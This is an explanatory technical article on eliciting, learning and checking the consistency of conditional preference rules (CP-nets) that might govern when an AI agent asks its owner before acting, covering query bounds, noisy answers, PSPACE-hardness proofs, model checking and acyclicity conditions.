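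The same paper gives lower bounds, which apply to any method that uses only comparisons between outcomes differing in one variable. For 20 two-valued variables they come to:

| Most parents any variable may have | Comparisons needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 |
| 3 | at least 160 |
| 10 | at least 20,480 |
| 19 (no limit) | 10,485,760 |

With no limit on the number of parents (the variables a preference depends on), the program may have to ask every possible question. Somewhat surprisingly, the worst case is a person whose preferences don't depend on anything. If she always prefers asking to acting alone, the program has to rule out every combination of circumstances that might have changed her mind. If someone's preferences depend on as many variables as the limit allows, the program can stop looking once it has found those variables.

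These counts assume that she prefers one option in every pair. If she may have no preference, a "no" to "do you prefer asking?" could mean that she prefers acting alone or that she doesn't mind. The program must then ask about each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of questions.

### Learning from past choices

A shop, or the owner of an agent with a long activity log, may already have records of choices and want to use them instead of asking questions. Lang and Mengin studied in 2009 when a CP-net without any dependencies fits such a record. According to Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi's summary of the results, how hard this is to determine depends on how "fits" is defined.

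Suppose the owner chose an agent that asked first, ran quick tests and delivered today over one that acted alone, ran full tests and delivered tomorrow. If independent rules have to imply her choice, she must prefer asking, quick tests and delivery today, because such rules don't rank two options when each is better in some way. Each choice therefore fixes her preference on every feature where the options differ, so a program can check a long list of choices quickly. But this standard can't accommodate tradeoffs. If she also chose full tests over quick ones with everything else the same, no set of independent rules would imply both choices.

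A weaker, more realistic standard is that the rules must not imply the opposite of any choice. The first choice then shows only that she prefers asking, or quick tests, or delivery today. This standard is harder to check than the stronger one, because deciding whether a long list of such either-or conditions can all hold at once is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

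Dependencies between variables make learning harder. Alanazi and colleagues cite a result by Dimopoulos and colleagues that, for acyclic CP-nets allowing two or more parents per variable, it is NP-hard even to decide whether a given network agrees with a list of comparisons. This remains true when the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two variables. Learning becomes efficient again if the outcomes in every recorded choice differ in only one variable. Real records seldom have this form, because shoppers choose among products that differ in many ways. A program that asks its own questions can isolate one difference at a time, which is its main advantage over one that only observes choices.

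### Missing and wrong answers

People skip questions, misread them and get bored. Alanazi and colleagues model this with a set of comparisons for which the person either says "I don't know" or gives the wrong answer. An adversary chooses the set in advance, and the person answers a repeated question the same way every time, so asking again gives no new information.

Exact learning is impossible if the adversary can corrupt every comparison that bears on one row of a table. With 20 variables and up to three parents, this takes 2^16 = 65,536 comparisons, fewer than 1% of the total. With no limit on parents, a single corrupted comparison may be enough, because a row with 19 parents applies in only one situation.

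If the bad answers are spread out, the program can correct for them by majority vote. For each question, it asks 19 similar ones, each with one of the other 19 variables changed. At most three of these changes affect a parent, so at least 16 of the 19 questions have the same true answer as the original. The majority is right even if she answers five of the 19 wrongly. If she never answers wrongly, she can skip 12 of the 19 and the majority will still be right.

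With this protection, checking all 135 comparisons would take 2,565 questions and about seven hours, even when each variable has at most one parent. Protecting only against skipped answers takes fewer questions, because the program needs the extra ones only where she gave no answer.

Voting relies on errors being spread out, and this matters more than how many there are. If the owner thinks "large" refers to lines of code but the designer meant risk, she will misunderstand all 19 similar questions in the same way, and the vote will produce the wrong answer.

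Other methods accept that the data contain contradictions and look for a network that fits reasonably well. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* describes one that allows for incoherent answers while it searches for each variable's parents, and reports tests on synthetic and real data. Liu and colleagues, whose work Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi also summarise, use statistical tests on records that may contain circles of preference. Their method constructs the preference graph itself, so its running time is exponential in the number of variables. Labernia and colleagues treat a group's shared preferences as the target and each member's departures from them as noise. This is reasonable for predicting sales, but a team that really disagrees about safety might not want a program to treat the minority view as noise.

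### Whether people's choices fit the rules

All these guarantees assume that the person's preferences have the form of a CP-net. In *Beyond theory and data in preference modeling*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should test such assumptions in controlled experiments with people. They wrote that existing data can mislead because cleaning may introduce bias and because the data may come from a different setting from the one under study. They presented an experimental design for testing whether people's preferences are consistent with a particular mathematical model.

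In one experiment described in the 2016 tutorial, the experimenters explained the diagrams and tables with an example about sandwiches, then asked participants to "draw a map of how you made your decisions during the experiment". The tutorial questions the common claim that CP-nets are easy to elicit and lists introspection among the limitations of existing methods. At that time there was no database of real people's CP-nets, so most of the evidence for the learning methods came from proofs and artificial data.

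In one experiment on how people interpret preference statements, participants ranked eight menus and compared 31 pairs. The all-else-equal reading, which CP-nets use, fit their answers less well than two alternatives, though the result concerns a single task. On the optimistic reading, "fish is better than meat" means that the best menu with fish beats the best menu with meat. The pessimistic reading compares the worst menus. People who write their own rules face this ambiguity. Comparison questions partly avoid it because they describe both outcomes in full, leaving no general statement to interpret.

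People also give different answers to different forms of the same question. In a study Kamishima and Akaho reported in 2010, consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and rated them a few minutes later. In 68% of cases, the ratings implied a different order from the ranking. One reversed pair among the 45 is enough to count as a different order, so the differences may be small.

Outright circles of choice seem to be rarer. In experiments published in 2012 on choices between gambles, very few people showed systematic circles, and only one of 136 showed them in two linked versions of the task. This is reassuring about simple choices but less so about rules, because a person could make all four judgments in the ask-or-act cycle, each about a different pair, without noticing that they form a circle.

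### Mistakes and newly formed preferences

An inconsistent answer may be a mistake in reporting a preference the person already has. If she prefers full tests but clicks the wrong button, further questions can recover the correct answer. The methods for handling missing and wrong answers all assume that the person has an existing preference to recover.

The other possibility is that she had no settled preference until somebody asked, and formed one while answering. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the research behind this view. People favour a medical treatment more when the description gives the survival rate than when it gives the mortality rate, even though the probabilities are identical. They express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The wording and order of survey questions have similar effects.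 Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference also helps to form it.

Framing is a particular problem for conditional rules because the description of an outcome is not part of the outcome. Suppose the owner wants the agent to act alone if she is told that a clean-up script keeps 97 of 100 files, but to ask first if she is told that it deletes three. Both descriptions refer to the same outcomes, so the tables would have to rank asking both above and below acting alone in the same situation. A designer could add the wording as a variable, but then the agent's behaviour would depend on how somebody described the script.

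Kanwal and Tran's review also suggests when each view is likely to be right. Making a choice changes later preferences mostly when the earlier ones were weak or uncertain. An engineer who has lost a production database probably has a settled view about backups, but she may have none about whether quick tests are acceptable for a two-line change on a Friday. The elicitation program will ask her about many cases of the second kind.

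A program can distinguish random slips from effects of wording, because slips should go in both directions while an effect of wording should shift the answers the same way each time. To do this, the program has to ask some questions twice in different words and vary the order between people. Alanazi and colleagues advise against repeating a question because it is likely to annoy the user. Their advice is sensible if the only aim is to ask fewer questions, but it also removes the easiest way to find out whether the user has a settled preference.

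Other reversals occur because the list of variables is incomplete. Hunger and lack of time both change what people want, according to Kanwal and Tran. If the owner wants the agent to ask in the morning and act alone in the afternoon, she may be responding consistently to a variable that nobody included, such as how busy she is. A majority vote would then erase a real dependence on that variable.

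### What an acyclic structure can hide

Designers can prevent contradictions during elicitation by putting the variables in a fixed order and allowing only earlier variables as parents, so that the dependency graph has no cycle. A contradiction would be a series of improving flips that leads back to its starting point. Among the variables that change in such a series, the one earliest in the order has parents that never change, so the same row of its table applies throughout. Under that row, each flip moves the variable to a better value, so it can't return to its original value and the series can't return to its start.

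The argument requires each row to be free of contradictions. *Logical conditional preference theories* (Cornelio, Loreggia and Saraswat, 2015) states the general result that a set of rules with an acyclic dependency graph is consistent if and only if it is locally consistent. Recording one answer for each row of a two-valued table guarantees local consistency.

But this only guarantees that the recorded rules are consistent, and they may still misrepresent the person's preferences. The owner with two favourite arrangements wants the agent either to ask about a large change or to make a small one alone. Her preferences are consistent, but each variable depends on the other. Suppose the designer puts scope first, so that it can't have parents, and the program asks her which scope she prefers when the agent asks first. She truthfully answers that large is better than small. The program records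 this as an unconditional rule, although it holds only when the agent asks first. It then correctly records that she wants the agent to ask about large changes and act alone on small ones.

The recorded rules rank the outcomes, from worst to best, as (small, ask), (small, act), (large, act), (large, ask). The agent therefore ranks a large change without asking above a small one without asking, which is the opposite of what she wants. If the program had assumed an agent that acts without asking, it would have recorded "small > large" and made a different mistake. Every answer was true and the rules pass any consistency check, so the error came from the required structure.

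The same format can also hide a contradiction. If the owner held the four rules of the ask-or-act cycle, a program with a fixed order would never ask the question that completes the cycle. The method of Alanazi and colleagues looks for each variable's parents separately, so it would return all four contradictory rules. Their proof assumes an acyclic graph and so doesn't cover her, but in practice getting these rules back would be useful because they would reveal the contradiction.

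With three two-valued variables, the outcomes are the corners of a cube and the possible flips are its twelve edges. Each CP-net assigns a direction to every edge, which gives the 4,096 networks counted earlier. Of these, 1,862 contain no cycle of outcomes and are therefore consistent. Only 488 have an acyclic dependency graph, so requiring one excludes almost three-quarters of the consistent networks. Real preferences are surely not spread evenly over these possibilities, and Boutilier and colleagues found it hard to think of natural cyclic examples. A designer could still ask for a few extra comparisons to test whether a supposedly unconditional preference reverses.

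### Rules drafted by a language model

People usually give instructions to an AI agent in prose. A language model could turn the prose into a draft of the rules, which could then be tested with comparison questions. This might save the person time. Alanazi and colleagues show that when every variable has two values and at most one parent, a suitable set of 2n comparisons distinguishes any CP-net on n variables from all the others. With 20 variables, confirming a correct draft would take 40 answers, while learning the same rules without a draft could take as many as 135. The 40 answers would confirm the draft only if the person's preferences had this structure.

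The draft would have to fill gaps that people rarely notice. "Check with me before any big change" states a preference about large changes. It leaves open whether the owner minds being asked about small ones, and whether asking is still better if it means running quick tests. A model might supply plausible answers to both and present them as part of what she said. The comparisons would need to cover these guesses in particular.

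If the model that drafts the rules also wrote the questions and had misinterpreted "big", it would probably repeat the error in every related question, and a majority vote can't correct errors clustered in this way. Its wording could also influence a person who hadn't made up her mind. It would be safer for the model to draft only the rules and for an ordinary program to generate the comparisons from a fixed template, with both outcomes described in full and in random order.

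## Why an exact consistency check is hard

A program can test any set of rules by building the preference graph and looking for a cycle. With n two-valued variables there are 2^n outcomes, and each differs from n others in a single variable. Counting every pair once gives n × 2^(n−1) comparisons that plain rules could make. The usual methods for finding a cycle look at each arrow about once, so the running time grows with this number. At ten million comparisons a second, the check would take:

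| Variables | One-variable comparisons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | under a millisecond |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | one second |
| 30 | about 16 billion | 27 minutes |
| 40 | about 22 trillion | 25 days |
| 50 | about 28 quadrillion | 89 years |

The company with 20 features can therefore get an exact answer almost at once. But a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more variables. Memory is also a limit, because keeping one bit for each outcome to mark whether the program has visited it takes 137 gigabytes for 40 variables and 141 terabytes for 50.

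Hardly anyone expects to find a method that is fast on every set of rules, even one that avoids building the graph, because deciding consistency is PSPACE-complete. Goldsmith and colleagues proved this, and the same result for deciding dominance, in a 2005 conference paper whose full version appeared in 2008. Both results hold even if every variable has two values and every table is complete and locally consistent. In 2003, Domshlak and colleagues had noted that nobody knew whether consistency was even in NP for CP-nets with circular dependencies.

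### Little memory, a great deal of time

Part of the proof shows that checking consistency is no harder than PSPACE. It uses a program that can guess. The program picks an outcome, then one improving flip after another, and reports a contradiction if it returns to the starting outcome. Because it doesn't record the route, it stores only the starting, current and next outcomes, which take 60 bits for 20 variables.

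Real programs cannot guess correctly, but a theorem that Walter Savitch proved in 1970 shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing. To check whether a chain of at most 2^20 flips leads from one outcome to another, the program tries every outcome as a halfway point. For each one, it checks whether at most 2^19 flips lead from the first outcome to the halfway point, and at most 2^19 from there to the second. It checks each half the same way, and after twenty halvings only single flips remain. It stores three outcomes at each of the twenty levels, so it needs about 1,200 bits. The search could take around 2^420 steps, far too many to run in practice, but PSPACE limits only memory.

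### Turning planning problems into rules

The harder part of the proof shows that a consistency checker could be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE. It starts from planning problems written in the language STRIPS. Each problem has some true-or-false variables, a start state, a goal state and a list of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be used, and effects, which hold afterwards. The question is whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this question is PSPACE-complete.

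Boutilier and colleagues had already translated preferences into planning problems. A table row that ranks three values becomes two actions, each moving the variable up one place when the row's condition holds. In tutorial slides, Goldsmith converts a table of cheese preferences, whose four rows depend on the sauce and the mushrooms, into four actions. A plan from one outcome to another is a chain of improving flips, so a planning program can answer dominance questions.

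That translation shows that dominance is no harder than planning. To show that it is as hard, Goldsmith and colleagues had to go the other way and express any planning problem as preference rules. An action with one effect is easy. "If the program is tested and offline, put it live" becomes

tested : live > offline

The precondition "offline" is left out because a flip to "live" can only start from "offline". If every action has only one effect, a chain of flips is the same thing as a plan.

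The hardness proof for consistency requires rules that contain a cycle exactly when a plan exists. Adding an action that leads from the goal back to the start turns any plan into a loop. However, the original actions may already contain loops, such as installing a package and removing it again, which would make the rules inconsistent whether or not the goal was reachable. The return action also usually changes several variables, but a flip can change only one.

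A binary counter prevents the unwanted loops, because every action adds one to it and nothing lowers it. With n variables there are 2^n states, so a plan that never repeats a state has at most 2^n − 1 actions. A counter made of n added variables, starting at zero, can count that many. Adding one can change several digits, as when 0111 becomes 1000, so each action needs n copies, one for each digit that might turn from 0 to 1. A few extra actions only raise the counter, so that a short plan can also end with the counter full, when no further action is possible.

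The return action is then available only at the goal with a full counter, and it restores the start state and resets the counter to zero. Any loop must use this action, because no other action lowers the counter. Between one use and the next, the other actions must lead from the start to the goal, so the loop contains a plan.

Finally, the construction splits every action into steps with one effect each. Each action gets a marker variable that is on while the action is in progress. The marker can turn on only if the action's preconditions hold and no other marker is on. The effects happen one at a time, and the marker turns off once they all hold. An action cannot begin if its effects already hold, because its marker could then switch on and off forever, creating a cycle that corresponds to no plan.

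Here is a small example. A program is untested or tested, and offline or live. It starts untested and offline, and the goal is tested and live. One action runs the tests and another puts a tested program live. Neither can be undone, so this example needs no counter. The return action is a rollback that changes both variables, so it has a marker with the values "idle" and "rolling back":

| Step | Rule |
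|---|---|
| Run the tests | idle : tested > untested |
| Put the program live | idle and tested : live > offline |
| Begin the rollback | tested and live : rolling back > idle |
| Discard the test results | rolling back : untested > tested |
| Take the program offline | rolling back : offline > live |
| End the rollback | untested and offline : idle > rolling back |

These rules allow six flips from (untested, offline, idle), in the order of the table, and the sixth returns to the start. The set is inconsistent because a plan exists. If we delete the second rule, no plan reaches the goal, and the other five rules are consistent. The rules are absurd as preferences, but the definition of consistency doesn't depend on what the variables mean.

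The translation also has to stay reasonably small, or it wouldn't prove anything about how hard checking is. A planning problem with 20 variables and 30 actions gets 20 counter variables, 600 copies of the original actions, 20 actions that only raise the counter, and one return action. Each of these 621 actions needs a marker variable, so the rules have 661 variables in all. The number of variables grows polynomially with the size of the planning problem.

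Without the return action, the same construction shows that dominance is PSPACE-complete even when the rules are consistent, as the counter guarantees here. So a team that knows its rules are consistent may still find it very hard to work out which of two outcomes is better. Narrowing the consistency question to a single outcome doesn't help either, because Goldsmith and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given outcome dominates itself is PSPACE-complete.

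### Filling the gaps in the tables

The rules in the example are locally consistent but have gaps. For instance, they don't rank live against offline when the program is untested and idle. A proper CP-net has no gaps, so Goldsmith and colleagues needed another step to extend the result to CP-nets.

Every variable x gets a twin, y, with the same two values. The better value of x is always the one that matches y. The better value of y is the one that matches x, unless all the other pairs match and an original rule allows x to change. In that case, the better value of y is the new value that the rule favours.

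One flip in the original set then becomes two flips in the new one, first of y and then of x. Between the two, no other improving flip is possible. If an outcome has mismatched pairs, every improving flip makes one of them match, so the new variables can't create a cycle of their own. Each variable has exactly one better value in every situation, so the tables are complete and locally consistent. The new set is consistent exactly when the old one is.

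However, each y depends on every other variable in the network. The 661 variables become 1,322, and half of them have 1,321 parents. The full preference table for one y would need 2^1,321 rows. The proof works because a logical formula can state the same preferences briefly. Goldsmith and colleagues say they don't know whether checking consistency is still PSPACE-complete for CP-nets in which every variable has only a few parents, or for those whose conditions are plain lists, such as "large and urgent".

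Neither gap is likely to help a team writing rules by hand very much. Its rules will usually form a generalized CP-net, and the hardness proof for those nets needs only conditions that join requirements with "and". The hardness result also extends to variables with more than two values, to TCP-nets and to CP-theories.

The proof that recognising a proper CP-net is coNP-complete is much shorter. Goldsmith and colleagues take an arbitrary logical formula F and add a new variable, z, with a single rule:

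not F : z > not-z

Every variable in F gets an unconditional preference, so only the table for z can have a gap, and it has one exactly when some situation makes F true. Deciding whether a formula can ever be true is the satisfiability problem, so a fast test for gaps would also solve satisfiability fast. All the rule sets in this proof are locally consistent, so the difficulty comes entirely from looking for gaps. Local consistency is quick to check for two-valued variables if each condition is a plain list, because the program can compare the rules two at a time, and thirty rules make only 435 pairs.

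### Contradictions with very long cycles

A cycle is the obvious proof that a set of rules is inconsistent, and the ask-or-act cycle takes four flips to write down. Others are much longer. Take three variables a, b and c, each with the values 0 and 1, and these six rules:

| Condition | Preference |
|---|---|
| b = 1 and c = 0 | a = 1 is better than a = 0 |
| b = 0 and c = 0 | a = 0 is better than a = 1 |
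| a = 0 and c = 1 | b = 1 is better than b = 0 |
| a = 1 and c = 1 | b = 0 is better than b = 1 |
| a = b | c = 1 is better than c = 0 |
| a ≠ b | c = 0 is better than c = 1 |

If we write each outcome as three digits, the improving flips run 000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100 → 000. This cycle passes through all eight outcomes, and there is no shorter one because each outcome has only one improving flip. The order is a Gray code, a list of binary numbers in which neighbours differ in one digit. The ask-or-act cycle is the two-variable version.

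The pattern extends to any number of variables n, with 2n rules and a single cycle of 2^n flips. The longer versions replace "a = b" with a condition on whether an even number of the earlier variables equal 1, which a fairly short formula can express. With 20 variables, there are 40 rules and the only cycle has 1,048,576 flips. Deleting any one of the 40 rules would make the other 39 consistent.

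Chains can be long even without circular dependence. Boutilier and colleagues report a result by Carmel Domshlak that the shortest chain between two outcomes can be exponentially long in an acyclic CP-net with two-valued variables, if there is no limit on the number of parents. Such a network contains no contradiction, but a chain showing why one outcome is better than another may be too long for anyone to read.

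An inconsistent set of rules can have a short proof of inconsistency even if its cycles are long. A mathematician could show in a paragraph that the Gray-code rules are inconsistent, without listing a million flips. PSPACE-completeness is a stronger reason than long cycles to think that short proofs don't always exist. If every inconsistent set had a proof that a program could check in polynomial time, NP and PSPACE would be the same class. The same reasoning applies to proofs that a set is consistent. Showing that the rules leave at least one undominated outcome is easier, because the outcome itself is the evidence, and deciding whether such an outcome exists is only NP-complete.

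This limits what a partial search can establish. Suppose a designer looks for every cycle of up to ten flips and finds none. She has ruled out the contradictions that her colleagues would find easiest to understand, and probably the ones they are most likely to write. But she would miss the contradiction in the 20-variable Gray-code rules.

### Exact checking with a model checker

Engineers face a similar problem when they verify hardware and software. They have a compact description of how a system moves from one state to the next and want to know whether it can ever reach a bad state. Programs called model checkers answer such questions. Santhanam, Basu and Honavar used one of them, NuSMV, to compare outcomes in *Dominance Testing Via Model Checking* (2010).

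The translation represents each outcome as a state and each flip as a step between states. An additional variable for every feature controls whether that feature may change in the next step, which prevents the model checker, NuSMV, from changing two features when a rule allows only one. Testing dominance then means checking whether a path leads from one state to another. If a path exists, the program has NuSMV check the claim that there is none. NuSMV finds this claim false and returns a counterexample, which is the chain of flips that proves dominance.

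Five years later, Santhanam, Basu and Honavar (2015), in *CRISNER*, described a tool that also checks consistency, for CP-nets, TCP-nets and CP-theories. It asks NuSMV to verify this formula for every possible starting outcome:

start ⇒ ¬EX (g = 1 ∧ EF start)

EX means "in some next state" and EF means "in some state reachable from here". The variable g is 1 if the last step was a real flip. The formula is therefore true when no flip away from the starting outcome can eventually lead back to it. The model also allows steps in which nothing changes, and without the condition on g, these would make every outcome appear to lead back to itself. For an inconsistent set, CRISNER returns a cycle, which shows the user which outcomes are involved.

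According to Iowa State University, where the tool was developed, CRISNER never builds the whole preference graph in advance. NuSMV expands it as far as the question requires, and it can store large sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them. The 2010 experiments give some idea of how much this helps. They used randomly generated networks with two-valued variables and tables of up to 15 rows:

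| Type of network | Variables | Average time for one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CP-nets with no loops even if arrow directions are ignored | 10 | 0.03 seconds |
| The same | 20 | 0.10 seconds |
| The same | 30 | 11.24 seconds |
| Other acyclic CP-nets | 4–20 | 0.10 seconds |
| Other acyclic CP-nets | 21–27 | 12.52 seconds |
| TCP-nets with as many importance statements as variables | 16–20 | 13.96 seconds |
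| TCP-nets with twice as many | 16–20 | under 60 seconds |

From 20 to 30 variables, the running time in the first group rose about 110-fold, while the number of possible one-variable comparisons rose 1,536-fold. The model checker avoids much of the work, but its running time still rose steeply at the largest sizes. Importance statements also added a lot of running time.

None of these runs tested consistency. Every network had an acyclic structure that guaranteed it was consistent, and the queries tested only whether one outcome dominated another. The 2015 paper doesn't report consistency tests either. In its preliminary tests, dominance queries with up to 30 variables took under a minute on average on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and performance fell quickly when variables had more than two values. Santhanam and colleagues state that they had not yet studied running times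 systematically. These figures are at best a rough guide to the running time of a consistency check on rules with circular dependence, which is the case where a team would need one.

*Constrained Optimization with Qualitative Preferences* (2021) makes the fair criticism that the translation makes dominance testing easier to implement but has not been shown to offer any further computational advantage. The hard cases remain after the translation. On the Gray-code rules, a standard search would extend its chains by one flip per round, so it would need about a million rounds with 20 variables and about a trillion with 40.

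### Hard cases and ordinary rule sets

The PSPACE result concerns the hardest rule sets and doesn't show how common they are. The rule sets in the proof have counters, markers for hundreds of actions and a twin for every variable, and no engineer would write rules like these to describe how an agent should behave. Santhanam and colleagues make a similar point with satisfiability, which is NP-complete even though well-designed programs often solve it quickly.

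The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because people who write satisfiability solvers can test them on large collections of problems from industry, while research on preference rules has had little comparable material. Random networks are a poor replacement. *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets* lists earlier experiments, including the one from 2010, and criticizes most of them for not describing exactly how the networks were generated. The rest used methods that favour some kinds of network over others, so their results may be misleading. Even a uniform sample would show what is typical of all possible networks, which may be very different from the networks people write.

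A better reason to expect ordinary sets to be manageable, at least for plain rules without importance statements, is that a program can check each group of variables that depend on each other in a circle separately, once for every setting of the group's outside parents. This works because the argument that acyclic dependencies prevent a cycle of outcomes also applies to these groups. In any cycle of outcomes, there is a group whose outside parents never change, and the flips within that group form a cycle by themselves.

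Suppose an agent has 100 two-valued variables, far too many for the brute-force method, but the largest group of mutually dependent variables has ten members and five outside parents. Those parents have 32 settings, and each setting allows at most 5,120 comparisons within the group, for a total of at most 163,840. A laptop could check them in a fraction of a second. The size of the largest mutually dependent group is therefore a better guide to how hard a set of plain rules will be to check than the total number of variables.

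## Conditions that guarantee consistency without a full check

A team can often show that its rules are consistent without searching the preference graph, by using a test called a *sufficient condition*. Any set of rules that passes the test is consistent, but some consistent sets fail, and these failures are false alarms. The test examines only the rules. With 100 two-valued variables, there may be only a few hundred rules, while the preference graph has about 10^30 outcomes. Tests that raise fewer false alarms usually take longer to run.

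### A dependency graph without cycles

The simplest way to guarantee consistency is to require that the rules are locally consistent and that their dependency graph has no cycle. The graph has *conditional arrows* from parents to children, and *importance arrows* from a rule's variable to any variables the rule lists as less important. For example, the rule "large : ask > act [tests]" adds a conditional arrow from scope to approach and an importance arrow from approach to tests.

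Wilson and Trabelsi (2011), in *Pruning Rules for Constrained Optimisation for Conditional Preferences*, state the requirement as an ordering of the variables. In every rule, the variables in the condition must come before the ranked variable, and the less important variables must come after it. Wilson and Trabelsi call a set of rules with such an ordering fully acyclic.

This ordering guarantees consistency because, as with fixed-order elicitation, the earliest variable that changes in a series of improvements can't return to its original value. This still holds with importance statements, because the variables they allow to get worse always come later in the ordering than the variable being improved.

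The agent's five-rule CP-net meets the condition because, with the variables in the order scope, approach, tests, every arrow points from an earlier variable to a later one. A program can find such an ordering, or show that none exists, in time proportional to the number of variables and arrows.

Many consistent sets fail, however. One is the earlier pair of rules in which asking and the tests each outweigh the other, but for different sizes of change:

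- large : ask > act [tests]
- small : full > quick [approach]

Importance arrows run in both directions between approach and tests, so no single ordering fits both rules. The rules need one ordering for large changes and another for small ones.

### Search trees

A *search tree* fixes the variables one at a time, and the next variable can differ between branches. Wilson used such trees to approximate dominance in *An Efficient Upper Approximation for Conditional Preference* (2006) and developed them into tests of consistency in his 2011 article.

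Rauer and colleagues write the two rules as a₁ : b₂ > b₁ [C] and a₂ : c₂ > c₁ [B], where A corresponds to scope, B to approach and C to tests. Here is their tree, turned on its side so that the best outcome is at the top:

```
SCOPE
├── large: APPROACH
│   ├── ask: TESTS
│   │   ├── quick     1. (large, ask, quick)
│   │   └── full      2. (large, ask, full)
│   └── act: TESTS
│       ├── quick     3. (large, act, quick)
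│       └── full      4. (large, act, full)
└── small: TESTS
    ├── full: APPROACH
    │   ├── act       5. (small, act, full)
    │   └── ask       6. (small, ask, full)
    └── quick: APPROACH
        ├── act       7. (small, act, quick)
        └── ask       8. (small, ask, quick)
```

The better of two outcomes is the one that takes the higher branch where their paths from the root separate. For example, (large, ask, full) and (large, act, quick) separate at the approach node, so the first ranks higher even though it is slower to test. The rules don't rank large against small, so either can go first in the tree.

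A tree *agrees* with a set of rules if it ranks the better outcome higher in every pair that a rule ranks. Wilson proved that a tree agrees exactly when two things are true of every rule:

1. On the path to any outcome that meets the rule's condition, the variable that the rule ranks comes before all its less important variables.
2. Wherever the tree branches on that variable, the better value comes above the worse one, unless the values fixed so far contradict the rule's condition.

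The tree above meets the first requirement because approach comes before tests on the large branch and after tests on the small branch. The second requirement applies even where the tree hasn't yet branched on the rule's condition. If a tree branched on approach before scope, the rule "large : ask > act" would require it to put asking first, because some of the outcomes below involve large changes. If the team also had the rule "small : act > ask", the tree would have to put acting alone first as well. It can't do both, so scope has to come before approach.

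An agreeing tree proves consistency because it ranks all the outcomes from worst to best, and every improvement moves up the ranking. It is enough to prove that such a tree exists without drawing it, which would require an endpoint for every outcome.

To prove consistency, though, the tree must separate every pair of outcomes. Wilson calls such a tree a complete search tree; it fixes every variable on every branch and ranks the values strictly. In the version that Wilson and Trabelsi describe, a branch may stop early, and the outcomes it hasn't separated count as tied. Ties are useful for approximating dominance when the rules may be inconsistent, but they can hide a contradiction. A tree that fixed only the tests would tie any two outcomes that differ only in approach, so it would never contradict "ask > act" or "act > ask", even if the team had adopted both.

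### Wilson's conditions

Wilson calls a set of rules *conditionally acyclic* if some complete search tree agrees with it. He also gives two stricter conditions that guarantee such a tree exists.

*Strong conditional acyclicity* requires that there is always a free variable to fix next. A variable is free if its preferences don't depend on the other unfixed variables and none of them outweighs it. There must be one whichever variables are already fixed, if any, and whatever their values. The two importance rules meet this condition because scope is free at the start, approach is free once the change is large, and tests are free once it is small.

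*Context-uniform conditional acyclicity* is stricter still. It uses a separate dependency graph for each situation, and none of the graphs may have a cycle. Each graph contains all the conditional arrows but only the importance arrows whose rules apply in that situation. In the example, both graphs have conditional arrows from scope to approach and from scope to tests. The graph for large changes adds an arrow from approach to tests, and the graph for small changes adds one from tests to approach. Neither graph has a cycle, so the rules meet this condition too. Rauer and colleagues compare the condition to the earlier one for TCP-nets.

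Testing either condition is coNP-complete, even if every variable has only two values, because there can be so many situations. If 20 two-valued variables affect which importance statements apply, there are over a million graphs. One graph with a cycle is a short proof that the rules fail the condition, but showing that they pass may require ruling out cycles in every graph.

### Counting the values in the conditions

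The 2025 paper by Rauer and colleagues introduced a condition that a program can test in polynomial time and that accepts more rule sets than plain acyclicity. It relies on the fact that one variable can reverse the preference over another only if the rules give different preferences for at least two values of the first variable. For example, if every rule about approach that mentions scope applies only when scope is "large", changing the scope can turn those rules on or off but can't replace them with opposite ones.

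For a locally consistent set of rules, the test has four steps:

1. Build the dependency graph, with its conditional and importance arrows.
2. For each conditional arrow, count how many different values of the parent appear in the conditions of rules about the child.
3. Drop every conditional arrow with a count of one. Keep all the importance arrows, including any that join the same two variables in the same direction as a dropped arrow.
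4. Look for a cycle among the remaining arrows. If there is none, the rules are consistent.

If the last step finds a cycle, the rules may or may not be consistent. The paper calls the condition cardinality-based conditional acyclicity, or cc-acyclicity, because it depends on these counts.

Three of the four ask-or-act rules make a set that passes:

- large : ask > act
- ask : small > large
- small : act > ask

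The dependency graph has a cycle between scope and approach, so this set fails the plain test. The two importance rules fail the counting test. The arrows come out as follows:

| Set of rules | Arrow | Kind | Values in the conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ask-or-act rules | scope → approach | conditional | large, small | keep |
| | approach → scope | conditional | ask | drop |
| Two importance rules | scope → approach | conditional | large | drop |
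| | scope → tests | conditional | small | drop |
| | approach → tests | importance | not counted | keep |
| | tests → approach | importance | not counted | keep |

The three ask-or-act rules leave a single arrow, which can't form a cycle, so they are consistent. The two importance rules leave a cycle between approach and tests, but they are also consistent, because the tree above satisfies both rules.

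The ask-or-act rules show why a program can safely drop an arrow with a count of one. The only rule about scope is "ask : small > large". A tree can therefore branch on scope first and rank small above large whether or not the agent asks. The rule requires this order if the agent asks, and no rule about scope applies if it acts alone, so either order is allowed in that case. The tree then branches on approach, ranking acting alone first for small changes and asking first for large ones. From worst to best, this gives (large, act), (large, ask), (small, ask), (small, act).

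The general proof works the same way. The remaining arrows have no cycle, so every branch of the tree can use the same ordering of the variables, with every arrow pointing forward. When a branch reaches a variable, the parents whose arrows remain already have fixed values. For each parent whose arrow was dropped, we assume the one value that appears in the conditions. Local consistency then guarantees an order for the variable's values in that situation. This order respects every rule about the variable that could still apply further down the branch, so the tree meets both of Wilson's requirements.

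Adding the fourth ask-or-act rule, "act : large > small", means that both "ask" and "act" appear in conditions for scope, so the arrow from approach to scope stays. The graph has a cycle, and the set correctly fails the test. But the consistent version of the ask-or-act rules, with both preferences about scope reversed, has the same conditions and therefore the same graph, so it fails too. The test can't distinguish the two versions because it doesn't use the information about which value is better.

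The counting test also adds nothing for complete CP-nets. A complete table has a row for every value of each parent, so every conditional arrow has a count of at least two and the test removes none. The test is more useful for rules that a team has collected piecemeal, because these often leave some situations uncovered. The test also applies to CP-theories, although it never removes importance arrows from the graph.

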